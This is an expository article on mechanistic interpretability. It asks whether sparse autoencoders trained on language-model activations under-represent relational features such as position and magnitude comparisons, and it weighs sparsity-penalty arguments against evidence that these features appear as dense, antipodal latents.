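# Do sparse autoencoders favour absolute features over relational ones?

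## Sparse dictionaries, absolute features and relational features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that a person can interpret. Researchers use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained network. The method assumes that each part is inactive on most inputs. This assumption suits a variable such as "this text is in Arabic", but it less clearly suits one that compares things, such as a word's distance from the start of its sentence, because every word has one. Researchers disagree about whether SAEs miss such comparative variables, distort them, or recover them in a form that is easy to misread.

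### Activations, directions and superposition

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this vector, the residual stream, as a running total. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector that the model has learned for that token, and every layer reads from it and adds its own output to it. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes one step as

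$$r_{\ell+1}(t) = r_\ell(t) + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(r_\ell)_t + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(r_\ell(t)),$$

where $r_\ell(t)$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. The MLP is a block of neurons that works on each position separately. The attention layer brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, and without it a token's vector could contain nothing about the words around it. An activation vector is the value of the residual stream, or of some other layer output, at one token. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

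Here, a feature is a variable that the studied model itself represents. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in activation space, and the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's current value. In the classic example from word vectors, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives the vector for "queen".

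A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, and a language model seems to keep track of far more than $d$ things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed with small networks how the excess can fit. They gave a network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was usually zero, it stored more of them, along directions that were no longer at right angles. This arrangement is superposition, and its cost is interference. If feature $i$ has the unit direction $w_i$ and the value $x_i$, then reading the stored vector $h$ along $w_i$ gives

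$$\langle w_i, h\rangle = x_i + \sum_{j\neq i}\langle w_i, w_j\rangle\, x_j,$$

and the sum on the right is noise from whatever other features are active. Features that are rarely active rarely collide, so they can share space cheaply. A variable with a nonzero value on every input collides all the time, and the toy result suggests that a network would give it a direction more or less to itself. How far this carries over from synthetic data to real language models is unclear.

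### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE is an attempt to undo the packing. It takes an activation vector $x$, computes a much longer list of numbers $f(x)$, its latents, and rebuilds $x$ from them. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*,

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

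Each latent has an encoder direction, a row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction, a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, which it adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The decoder directions together form the dictionary. The function $\sigma$ sets most latents to zero. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)),$$

the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty $S$, with $\lambda$ fixing how much error a given amount of sparsity is worth.

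Recovering a long list of latents from a short activation vector has infinitely many solutions. Sparsity makes the problem solvable by requiring most latents to be zero, which narrows down the solutions. Zhao adds a geometric reason. If two latents are always active together, any rotation of their two directions within the same plane can reconstruct $x$ equally well, so neither direction need mean anything on its own. If they usually fire separately, most rotations would make the code less sparse, so one pair can be identified from the data. Classical sparse coding solves an optimisation problem for every input. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the SAE's encoder as a fast substitute that predicts the solution in a single pass.

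Three forms of sparsity are common. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latent values. The penalty grows with the size of each value as well as with the number of active latents, so it shrinks the values. For a single unit-length direction whose true value is $a$, and a penalty with weight $\lambda$, the loss is lowest at $a - \lambda/2$ if $a > \lambda/2$.

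Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty and used TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. They trained a TopK SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed JumpReLU, which gives each latent a learned threshold and leaves any value above it unchanged. Their penalty counts the active latents, so each one adds $\lambda$ to the loss however large its value is.

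In practice, all three keep latent activations non-negative. A variable that can be negative or positive along one line therefore uses two latents that point in nearly opposite directions, called an antipodal pair.

### Absolute and relational features

An absolute feature is a variable whose value depends on one item alone, such as "this token is a French word". The value of a relational feature depends on an item's relation to another item or to its context. For example, "this number is the larger of the two" is true of 7 if the other number is 3, but false if it is 9. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) makes the same distinction for objects and gives a comparison of two objects' weights as an example of information that belongs to neither object by itself.

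Whether a variable is absolute or relational depends on what it means, and doesn't determine how a network stores it. For example, once attention has brought information about two numbers to one token, the model can add a direction for "larger" to that token's residual stream, and an SAE could have a latent for that direction. But a standard SAE works on one activation vector at a time, so it can't detect a relation that exists only between the vectors of two tokens. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) treats such relations as a real possibility in transformers.

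Three relational variables serve as test cases in what follows:

- Position is a token's distance from some boundary, such as the start of its sentence or of the whole text. Every token has one.
- Relative magnitude is which of two quantities is larger, or where a quantity falls in an order. It has a value only where there is something to compare, so it may be rare in ordinary text and present on every line of a dataset of comparisons.
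- Salience relative to the context is how much an item stands out from its surroundings. A word in capitals stands out in a lower-case paragraph and disappears in a headline set entirely in capitals.

### Relational does not mean dense

The activation density of a latent is the fraction of tokens on which it fires, and L0 is the average number of latents active per token. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found fewer than 80 such latents in an SAE with about 131,000, or under 0.06%. Position is both relational and dense, but a feature can have one property without the other.

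| | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Part of speech | A rare topic or script |
| Relational | Distance from the start of the sentence | "This token repeats an earlier one" |

Sun and colleagues found part-of-speech latents in the early layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. The firing of these latents roughly tracks whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb rather than a word like "the" or "in", with an AUC of about 0.8 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A word's part of speech can depend on its context, but "run" belongs to this group whether it is a noun or a verb. Many of these latents are also only just dense, with densities a little above 5% or 10%. SAEs trained on the same model also contain latents that are both dense and relational, which track a token's distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text.

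An example of a sparse absolute feature is the latent for Arabic script that Bricken and colleagues describe. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires.

SAE latents can be both sparse and relational. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the outputs of attention layers. In GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, they found latents that detect duplicate tokens. Across several models they also found latents for induction, the prediction that whatever followed a token earlier will follow it again. There are hundreds of these, each for one particular next token. For example, the latent for "board" fires on "black" when "blackboard" has appeared earlier in the text. It is relational because it depends entirely on what came earlier, and sparse because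 it is almost always off.

How sparse a relation looks depends partly on how finely the dictionary divides it. Gao and colleagues report that a latent in GPT-2 Small for repetition in general is active on about 20% of tokens.

Evidence about density is therefore relevant to relational features only if they are dense. If SAEs handled dense variables badly, they would handle both sentence position and part of speech badly, but the latent for "board" would be unaffected.

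### Probes and interventions

A low training loss does not show that an SAE's latents match the model's features. Zhao treats an SAE as a proposal that still needs tests independent of the SAE.

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that researchers train with labels to read a known variable from activations. To look for sentence position, they would label every token with its distance from the start of the sentence and fit weights that predict this distance from the residual stream. If the probe also predicts position in new text, the residual stream encodes position linearly, whether or not any latent does.

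Gao and colleagues applied the same idea to the SAE itself. For each of 61 yes-or-no tasks, they fitted a one-variable classifier to each latent and recorded the best score. They used each latent's value before the activation function, so a high score shows that some encoder direction lines up with the label, but does not show that the latent activates on the right inputs. The tasks include identifying the language of a text, a person's occupation and the topic of a news story. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the measure relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. Such a suite includes a relational feature only if someone thinks to write a task for it.

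A probe can also succeed on a variable that the model never uses. Researchers can test whether the model uses it with causal interventions, in which they change the activations and observe the output. In ablation, they remove a latent's contribution; in steering, they add its decoder direction. Bricken and colleagues subtracted the Arabic latent's activity, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic script. They then fixed the latent at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of numbers from 1 to 10, and the resulting text was consistent with their interpretation of the latent.

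Activation patching needs no latent at all. Researchers run the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one, for instance with two numbers swapped, and copy an internal state from the clean run into the corrupted run. With $m$ as a measure of the behaviour, such as the model's preference for one answer over the other, the share that the patch restores is

$$\rho = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

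A value near 1 means that the copied state carries most of what the corrupted run had lost. Zhao lists ways interventions can mislead. An edit can push the model into a state it never reaches on real text, and a second mechanism can compensate for the one the researchers removed. Wattenberg and Viégas add that the direction that best predicts a behaviour may differ from the one that best controls it, so a probe's direction can be a poor choice for steering.

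Together, the checks can help distinguish a feature that the SAE missed from one that the model lacks. If a probe reads a variable from the activations and intervening on the same direction changes the model's behaviour as expected, there is good reason to count the variable as a feature of the model. If the SAE has no matching latent, it has left the feature in the reconstruction error or spread it over other latents. Spreading can happen through feature absorption, where a specific latent carries the direction of a general one and the general one does not activate. If the probe succeeds but a range of interventions has no effect, the SAE may have missed nothing that the model uses.

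### Three views

One view is that the sparsity penalty works against relational features because it acts as a prior that latents are mostly zero. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) makes a related argument, using a minimal model in which sparsity favours simple cues over the more complex behaviour that accompanies them. A rival view, drawing on work by Sun and colleagues, is that sparse dictionaries do find relational variables, but as dense latents that are easy to mistake for by-products of training. Others blame the dictionary's linear form rather than its sparsity. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that adding a "duck" vector to a "capybara" vector gives the same sum whether the duck is perched on the capybara or the capybara on the duck.

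## The view that the sparsity penalty works against relational features

On this view, the sparsity penalty in the training objective discourages features that encode comparisons. For example, a variable for how much larger one number is than another is zero only when the two are equal, so the penalty applies to it almost every time there are two numbers to compare. Training would therefore tend to shrink the variable or leave it out, even if the model being studied relies on it.

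### The penalty as a prior

SAEs take their objective from sparse coding, which began as a way to study vision. Its inventors looked for a dictionary of image patterns that could rebuild any natural image as a weighted sum, with few weights far from zero. *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes* (Olshausen, 1996) gave this search a probabilistic interpretation. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) focused on dictionaries that have more elements than the input has dimensions, as SAE dictionaries usually do.

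The interpretation starts from an assumption about where an activation vector $x$ comes from. Suppose $x$ is a sum of decoder directions, the columns of a matrix $D$, weighted by the latents $z$, plus Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each dimension. Suppose also that each latent independently follows a distribution that falls as its penalty $S(z_i)$ rises. Then

$$P(x\mid z)\propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-Dz\rVert_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad P(z)\propto\prod_i \exp\!\big(-\beta\,S(z_i)\big).$$

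The first expression is the likelihood and the second is the prior, the belief about $z$ before seeing $x$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of $z$ given $x$ is proportional to their product. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by $-2\sigma^2$ gives

$$-2\sigma^2\log P(z\mid x)=\lVert x-Dz\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_i S(z_i)+\text{constant},\qquad \lambda=2\sigma^2\beta.$$

Apart from the decoder bias, the right-hand side is the SAE's loss. The squared error comes from the log likelihood and the penalty from the log prior, so the code with the lowest loss is the most probable one. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) apply the same reading to current SAEs and add that the prior treats token positions as independent.

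For the L1 penalty, the prior is a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and tails that fall off exponentially. A difference spread evenly between its lowest and highest values has a very different distribution, as does a variable that is always either $+1$ or $-1$. Olshausen similarly says that, among codes with the same total squared size, the penalty should favour the one with the fewest nonzero components.

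The standard SAE objective also uses the same prior for every latent, with a single $\lambda$. Olshausen pointed out that each coefficient could instead have its own $\beta_i$, fitted to the data. A variable that is usually active could then have a weaker penalty. But he warned that the fitted priors could become flat, because his method considers only the single best code for each image and a flat prior allows perfect reconstruction.

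"Latents are mostly zero" is a loose description of the L1 prior, though. This prior is a Laplace distribution, which, according to *Learning and Inference in Sparse Coding Models with Langevin Dynamics* (2022), expresses sparsity only weakly, because it has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given average absolute value. A variable drawn from it is almost never exactly zero, and the code contains zeros only because the method picks the most probable value. A prior under which latents are exactly zero most of the time has a spike of probability at zero, but the most probable code under such a prior is zero for every input.

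*Bayesian l0-regularized Least Squares* (2017) points out that the solution to a penalised problem can be the most probable code under one prior and the average code under another. The penalty therefore doesn't imply a single prior belief, and the case against it is safer if it rests on what the penalty does to particular values.

### What the penalty does to a comparison

Suppose the model stores a difference $d$, uniformly distributed between $-1$ and $1$, along one direction of unit length. According to *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), if each latent responds to only one feature and different features occupy orthogonal subspaces, the L0 or L1 loss splits into a separate term for each feature. Under those conditions, this direction can be studied alone.

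With $\lambda = 0.4$, the best code for $d$ minimises

$$(d-z)^2+0.4\,|z|.$$

As in the previous section, the L1 penalty takes $\lambda/2$ off the size of the value, which is 0.2 here, and anything smaller than that becomes zero:

$$z^*=\operatorname{sign}(d)\,\max(|d|-0.2,\;0).$$

An SAE with non-negative latents needs an antipodal pair of latents for this, with the same total loss. Each latent can reach the optimum exactly, using an encoder that subtracts 0.2 and then applies the ReLU.

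A difference of 0.9 comes out as 0.7, and a difference of 0.15 comes out as zero. The 20% of inputs that come out as zero are the near-ties, where the two quantities are hardest to tell apart. The average squared error is about 0.035, or about 10% of the mean square of $d$, which is $1/3$.

A rare feature with the same energy might fire on only 1% of inputs. Its size when active would then be about 5.77, because $0.01\times 5.77^2\approx 1/3$. The penalty subtracts the same 0.2 from it, which is about 3.5% of its size.

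| | Comparison with a value on every input | Feature active on 1% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0 to 1 in either direction | 5.77 when active |
| Energy | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Average absolute value, which the L1 penalty multiplies by $\lambda$ | 0.5 | 0.058 |
| Share of energy lost | about 10% | about 0.1% |
| Loss saved by representing it | 0.171 | 0.311 |

The last row shows how much the best code lowers the total loss compared with having no latent represent the variable. Representing the comparison still lowers the loss, so an SAE with spare latents should do so. An SAE that is short of latents is less likely to, because the comparison needs two latents and lowers the loss by about 0.085 for each, while the rare feature needs one and lowers it by 0.311.

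The comparison's disadvantage is much smaller under an L0 penalty. Each active latent then adds a fixed amount $\lambda_0$ to the loss, so keeping $d$ lowers the loss only if $d^2>\lambda_0$. With $\lambda_0=0.04$ the threshold is again 0.2, and the same 20% of inputs give zero. But values above the threshold keep their full size, and the energy lost falls from about 10% to 0.8%. The comparison is active 80 times as often as the rare feature and so incurs 80 times the penalty, a far larger ratio than under L1. Even so, representing it now lowers the loss by 0.299, compared with 0.333 for the rare feature. Most of the disadvantage in this example therefore came from L1 shrinking the values.

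Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, who introduced the Gated SAE in 2024, list this shrinkage among the L1 penalty's undesirable biases. The Gated SAE chooses which directions to use separately from estimating how strongly each is present.

TopK has no fixed threshold. If $k$ latents can be active, it keeps $d$ only when $d$ is larger than the $k$-th largest of the other latents on that token. A difference of 0.3 might therefore be kept in a simple sentence but dropped in one that strongly activates many other latents. Near-ties are still the first to be dropped.

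### Recovery without a penalty

There is also a theoretical argument that sparsity affects an SAE even when its loss has no sparsity penalty. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied when an SAE can recover a known set of features from a superposed mixture of them. In their model, the features are independent and each is zero with the same probability. A matrix maps them into fewer dimensions, where any feature directions that are not orthogonal point away from each other. The SAE has no biases, shares weights between its encoder and decoder, and trains on reconstruction error alone.

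Under these assumptions, Cui and colleagues derive an optimal SAE whose encoder directions are the model's own feature directions, but its latents can still have the wrong values. In one example, three features with values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 share two dimensions. The first feature has one dimension to itself, and the other two point in opposite directions along the other dimension. Their values mostly cancel, leaving 0.2, so the SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The largest feature now appears smaller than the first. As the features become extremely sparse, two of them are almost never active at once, so the cancellation stops and the optimal SAE recovers every value exactly.

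This supports the general idea that SAEs need sparse features, but it is weaker evidence about a single dense comparison among thousands of sparse features, because all the features in the model are equally sparse. However, the first feature in the example has its own dimension, and the SAE recovers its value of 0.5 exactly. Toy Models of Superposition suggested that networks tend to give dense variables their own directions. If they do, an SAE could recover a dense comparison in the same way. Where values do cancel, the information is lost before the activation reaches the SAE. Values of 1.0 and 0.8 contribute the same amount to the vector as values of 0.2 and 0, so changing the penalty could not help the SAE tell them apart.

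### A stable cue and a varied remainder

Ma, Liang and colleagues give the most developed version of the argument about sparsity in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*. They studied latents that fire more on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, which researchers had therefore labelled "reasoning features". Reasoning text also has distinctive wording, such as frequent use of "wait" or "let", so a latent could separate it from other text by detecting the wording alone.

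Their model splits the activation on reasoning text into two parts:

$$h=a\,v_1+b\,g.$$

The direction $v_1$ represents a cue that reasoning text reliably contains, with strength $a$. The vector $g$ represents everything that differs between pieces of reasoning, including the phrasing and the way the problem divides into steps. It is Gaussian and spans $n$ directions orthogonal to one another and to $v_1$. Each coordinate of $g$ has variance $1/n$, so the expected energy of $b\,g$ is $b^2$ for any $n$.

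Ma and colleagues then give the SAE the best possible dictionary, with one element along each of these directions. Without a penalty it would reconstruct $h$ perfectly, so any loss must come from the penalty. The L1 problem separates into one problem per direction, each solved as in the example above, by subtracting $\lambda/2$ from the size of the coordinate, or setting the coordinate to zero if it is smaller than that. The cue goes from $a$ to $a-\lambda/2$, whatever the value of $n$. But each coordinate of the variation has a typical size of $b/\sqrt{n}$, which shrinks as $n$ grows, while the threshold stays at $\lambda/2$. With enough directions, almost every coordinate of the variation falls below the threshold and is set to zero.

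Their Theorem 3.1 puts a limit on the energy that remains in the code for the variation, $z_{\text{var}}$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_{\text{var}}\rVert_2^2\;\le\; b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u},\qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}.$$

The proof also contains an exact formula for the same quantity. With $\Phi$ and $\phi$ for the cumulative distribution and density of a standard normal variable, the retained share of $b^2$ is

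$$2\left[(1+u^2)(1-\Phi(u))-u\,\phi(u)\right].$$

Setting $\lambda/b=0.4$ gives the following values.

| Directions of variation, $n$ | Theorem's limit on the retained share | Exact retained share | Share left as squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 1, so no constraint | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| 25 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.054 | 0.012 | 0.92 |
| 400 | 0.00007 | 0.000006 | 0.9999 |

The last two columns do not add up to 1, because shrinking a value by a tenth lowers its energy by 19% but leaves an error of only 1%. The pattern is the same on either measure. The penalty removes half the variation at 25 directions and nearly all of it at 100, while the cue loses only $\lambda/2$ throughout.

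For TopK, Ma and colleagues show that the retained share is at most

$$\frac{k}{n}\,\big(2\ln(2n)+2\big).$$

With 1,000 directions, this is 17% for $k=10$ but 86% for $k=50$. The limit is therefore informative only when $k$ is far smaller than the number of directions. The cue survives whenever it exceeds the $k$-th largest coordinate of the variation.

The model leaves out much of what happens in a real SAE. It finds the best code for a fixed dictionary, so it does not describe how the dictionary is learned. Gaussian variation is also the hardest case for sparse coding, because it is the same in every direction and no choice of directions makes it sparse. If real reasoning used a few dozen recurring patterns, an SAE could have a latent for each and represent most of the variation with a low sparsity penalty. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, and distinguish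 the effect from feature absorption, which concerns general and specific features.

### Testing candidate reasoning features

The experiments cover 22 configurations, each a combination of a model, a layer, a dataset and a way of ranking latents. Fourteen of them form the main study, on two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and a version of Llama 8B trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Six more use older Gemma and Llama models, and the last two repeat one configuration with different rankings. The reasoning text came from one dataset of worked solutions to hard mathematics problems and another of general questions with written-out reasoning. It was compared with ordinary web text.

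For each configuration, Ma and colleagues recorded each latent's highest activation within a 64-token passage. They then ranked latents by effect size, the difference in this activation between the two kinds of text, measured in standard deviations, and took the top 100 as candidates. In the main study, the candidates' average effect size was between 0.68 and 1.04, so they did separate the two kinds of text.

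In the first test, token injection, Ma and colleagues found the tokens that most strongly activated each candidate and inserted a few into web text, usually three in a passage of 64. They tried eight ways of inserting them and used the strongest result. In the main study, this raised the activation of 45% to 90% of candidates by an effect size of at least 0.2. With the remaining configurations included, the range was 43% to 96%.

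By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect. If only large effects of 0.8 or more count, 23% to 66% of candidates qualify in the main study, and just 1% or 2% in Gemma 2 2B. In one configuration of the larger Gemma 3 model, injection raised the average activation from 417 to 550, almost the 558 found on reasoning text. The median rose from 26 to 69, less than half of the 144 on reasoning text. Individual tokens clearly explain a lot of what these latents respond to, but the amount varies widely between models.

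The second test was for candidates that had not responded to injection. Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, examples of text that activated a candidate, and had it propose what pattern the latent was detecting. Gemini then wrote two kinds of counterexample: text that fitted the pattern but contained no reasoning, and paraphrases of reasoning text that avoided the pattern. Text without reasoning counted if it activated the latent to more than half of its highest value on reasoning text, and a paraphrase counted if the activation fell below 5% of that value.

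In the main study they tested 248 candidates this way, and Gemini classified none as a genuine reasoning feature. None of the 126 tested in the other configurations passed either. For example, one latent in the smaller Gemma 3 model seemed to respond to words like "separately" and "individually" in a sequence of steps. Instructions for packing china and ironing shirts activated it strongly, but a paraphrased explanation of multiplication shortcuts did not.

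Zero out of 374 is a striking result, but it is hard to know how many would have passed a fair test. Ma and colleagues did not run the procedure on a latent already known to represent something abstract, so it is unclear how often it rejects good features. The line between reasoning and other text is also debatable, since working out the order in which to pack china involves some planning. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out latents that mix wording with reasoning, or reasoning that is spread over many latents.

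Ma and colleagues also steered the larger Gemma 3 model with each of its three highest-ranked latents, adding the latent's decoder direction at twice its highest activation on reasoning text. On the AIME 2024 mathematics exam, accuracy was 26.7% without steering and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy was 37.9% without steering and 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3% with it. The fall to 13.6% is large, although they describe the results as minimal changes or degradations. That score is also well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that steering disrupted the model's answers in general. None of the three latents improved accuracy, but the intervention was so strong that this is only weak evidence about what they represent.

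### How much of this applies to comparisons

The experiments do not show that sparsity caused the pattern. Each configuration used one existing SAE, with no comparison against SAEs trained under weaker or stronger penalties. The Gemma 3 SAEs also used L0 regularisation, while Theorem 3.1 is about L1. The selection method could also have produced much of the result. It ranked latents by their highest activation in a passage, which favours latents that spike on a few tokens over those that stay moderately active through a whole argument. The results would therefore look the same whether the preference for cues came from the ranking or from the SAE.

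Some of the rejected candidates count against the view. Gemini described one as detecting a phrase of purpose, such as "to reach the temple", followed by words like "first" and "must". It described another as responding to "I" or "my" combined with words for planning a sequence of steps. These latents may have nothing to do with reasoning, but if the descriptions are right, the SAE found features that depend on how words relate to the words around them, which makes them relational in the sense used here.

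A more basic limit is that the theorem contrasts variables that occupy one direction with variables that occupy many, and a comparison can be either. "This number is the larger of the two" may need only one direction, like the cue. In the table, variation in a single direction keeps 72% of its energy and leaves only 4% as error. An absolute variable can also need many directions, as the identity of the current word presumably does.

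Some relations, such as which person in a story owns which object, probably need many directions. The theorem would apply to them if many coordinates were active at once and all of them were small. It would not apply to the induction latents, such as the one for "board", because only a few of them should be active at once, and a sparsity penalty suits that structure.

The worked example fits a comparison better, and it shows distortion near zero. The latents preserve the sign of $d$ on 80% of inputs, so someone who read the sign from them and guessed on the rest would be right 90% of the time. The distortion also depends on how large the variable is in the activations. If the model stored the same difference on a scale from $-5.77$ to $5.77$, the penalty would set the latents to zero on only 3.5% of inputs.

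A comparison with two possible values would do even better. If the model stores "larger" as $+1$ and "smaller" as $-1$, the L1 penalty shrinks these to $+0.8$ and $-0.8$, so neither becomes zero. The decoder bias can also help. Because it adds the same vector to every reconstruction, it can supply the more common value without adding to the L1 penalty, and a latent can mark the exceptions. A two-valued variable therefore never needs a latent that fires on more than half of inputs, however often either value occurs.

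The problem remains for graded comparisons. The SAE would contain one latent for "clearly larger" and another for "clearly smaller", with nothing in between. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the model ignores small differences, when the penalty caused the gap. If so, the gap should widen as the penalty increases. Researchers could test this by training several SAEs on the same activations with different values of $\lambda$ and checking them against a linear probe for $d$.

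## The view that sparse dictionaries do find them, as dense latents

The opposing view is that an SAE benefits from representing a variable that is present on every token, because leaving it out would worsen reconstruction on every token. Relational features of this kind should then appear among the dense latents, which researchers have often taken for noise. Most of the evidence comes from Sun and colleagues' study of SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B. They make a good case that dense latents reflect something in the model's activations, but most of the kinds they identified don't represent comparisons.

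### Why reconstruction favours dense variables

The worked example in the previous section gave a comparison and a rare feature the same average energy, which made the rare feature very large whenever it was active. The result changes if the two are equally large when active. Suppose a variable has a direction to itself, is active on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and has a mean square of $v$ on those tokens. If each active latent adds $\lambda_0$ to the loss, representing the variable lowers the average loss by

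$$p\,v-p\,\lambda_0=p\,(v-\lambda_0).$$

The reduction in reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty both scale with a variable's density. With $v=1/3$ and $\lambda_0=0.04$, representing a variable present on every token lowers the loss by 0.293, while representing one present on 1% of tokens lowers it by 0.003. An SAE with too few latents for both would reach a lower loss by representing the dense one. Which example is closer to a real model depends on how large the model's dense variables are.

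In a post of March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, explain why an L0 penalty does little to prevent dense latents. If latent $i$ fires on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens and the SAE has $M$ latents, the average penalty is

$$\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i=\lambda M\bar p,$$

where $\bar p$ is the mean density. The penalty depends on this mean and not on how widely the densities vary around it. In an SAE with 131,000 latents and an L0 of 100, a latent that fires on half of all tokens accounts for only 0.5 of the 100. The same argument applies to TopK, which fixes L0 through $k$.

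SAEs can also devote many latents to a direction because activations vary a lot along it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a case study by Braun and colleagues in which an SAE trained only on reconstruction assigned 593 latents to a cluster around one high-variance direction. A version that was also trained to preserve the model's later activity assigned two. SAEs can therefore use latents to represent detail that the rest of the model makes little use of, so the existence of a latent is weak evidence that its variable matters.

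Variance doesn't fully explain dense latents, though. A workshop paper, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, reported that dense latents align with the principal components of the residual stream, the directions along which it varies most. Sun and colleagues found that one pair of latents reconstructs most of the top component, but the other dense latents lie mostly outside the space spanned by even the top five. Changing L0 or the dictionary size didn't remove the pair or add many latents like it.

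### Retraining without the dense directions

If dense latents were a by-product of training, an SAE should produce them from almost any activations. Sun and colleagues tested this at layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. They trained a TopK SAE on a billion tokens of web text and found the subspace that its dense latents span. They then removed each activation vector's component in this subspace and trained a new SAE on what was left. As a control, they trained another SAE after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. They ran the experiment with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

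At both sizes, the SAE trained without the dense subspace had far fewer dense latents than either the original or the control. Sun and colleagues describe the number as virtually none. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents, which levelled off within about the first 100,000 steps.

This is good evidence that dense latents depend on particular directions in the activations. The control is weakened by matching the number of directions removed but not the variance. Dense latents are active more often, so their subspace probably contains more variance than the subspace of an equal number of sparse latents. Removing an equal amount of variance from elsewhere would be a fairer test. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model uses the directions, since an SAE would learn dense latents for any direction that varies enough on most tokens.

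### Opposite latents on one line

Dense latents tend to come in antipodal pairs. To measure this, Sun and colleagues gave each latent $i$ an antipodality score,

$$s_i=\max_{j\neq i}\Big(\cos\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(i)},W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(j)}\big)\cdot\cos\big(W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(i)},W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(j)}\big)\Big),$$

where the superscripts pick out the encoder and decoder directions of single latents. If latent $j$ has an encoder cosine of $-0.95$ and a decoder cosine of $-0.98$ with latent $i$, the product is 0.93. Two near-duplicates would also score highly, because both cosines would be positive, but Sun and colleagues checked and found no such cases.

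The score rises strongly with density. Most dense latents score above 0.9, especially those that fire on more than 30% of tokens. The pattern also holds for TopK SAEs on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, and for a JumpReLU SAE at an earlier layer of Gemma.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, explains the pairs with a model in which the data vary along a single line. Under an L1 penalty, the best dictionary uses one latent if the variable is sparse and two opposite latents if it is dense. The decoder bias is what makes one latent possible at all, since it can sit near the bottom of the range and leave the latent to add the rest. For the difference $d$ of the previous section, uniform between $-1$ and $1$ with $\lambda=0.4$, the losses are:

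| Latents for $d$ | Best decoder bias along the line | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.333 |
| One | $-0.31$ | 0.201 |
| An antipodal pair | 0 | 0.163 |

A pair of latents is better because it keeps the values small, which lowers the L1 penalty. A single latent needs a large value whenever $d$ is near the top of its range. But one latent already provides most of the improvement, so an SAE that is short of latents might represent only one side of a comparison.

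The explanation applies less well to the SAEs that Sun and colleagues studied, because TopK and JumpReLU limit how many latents are active, not how large their activations are. With an L0 penalty of 0.04 per active latent, a single latent and a pair have exactly the same loss for this $d$, about 0.035. In both cases the latents are inactive on 20% of inputs. A pair does better only if the values of $d$ cluster in the middle of the range, where neither latent needs to be active.

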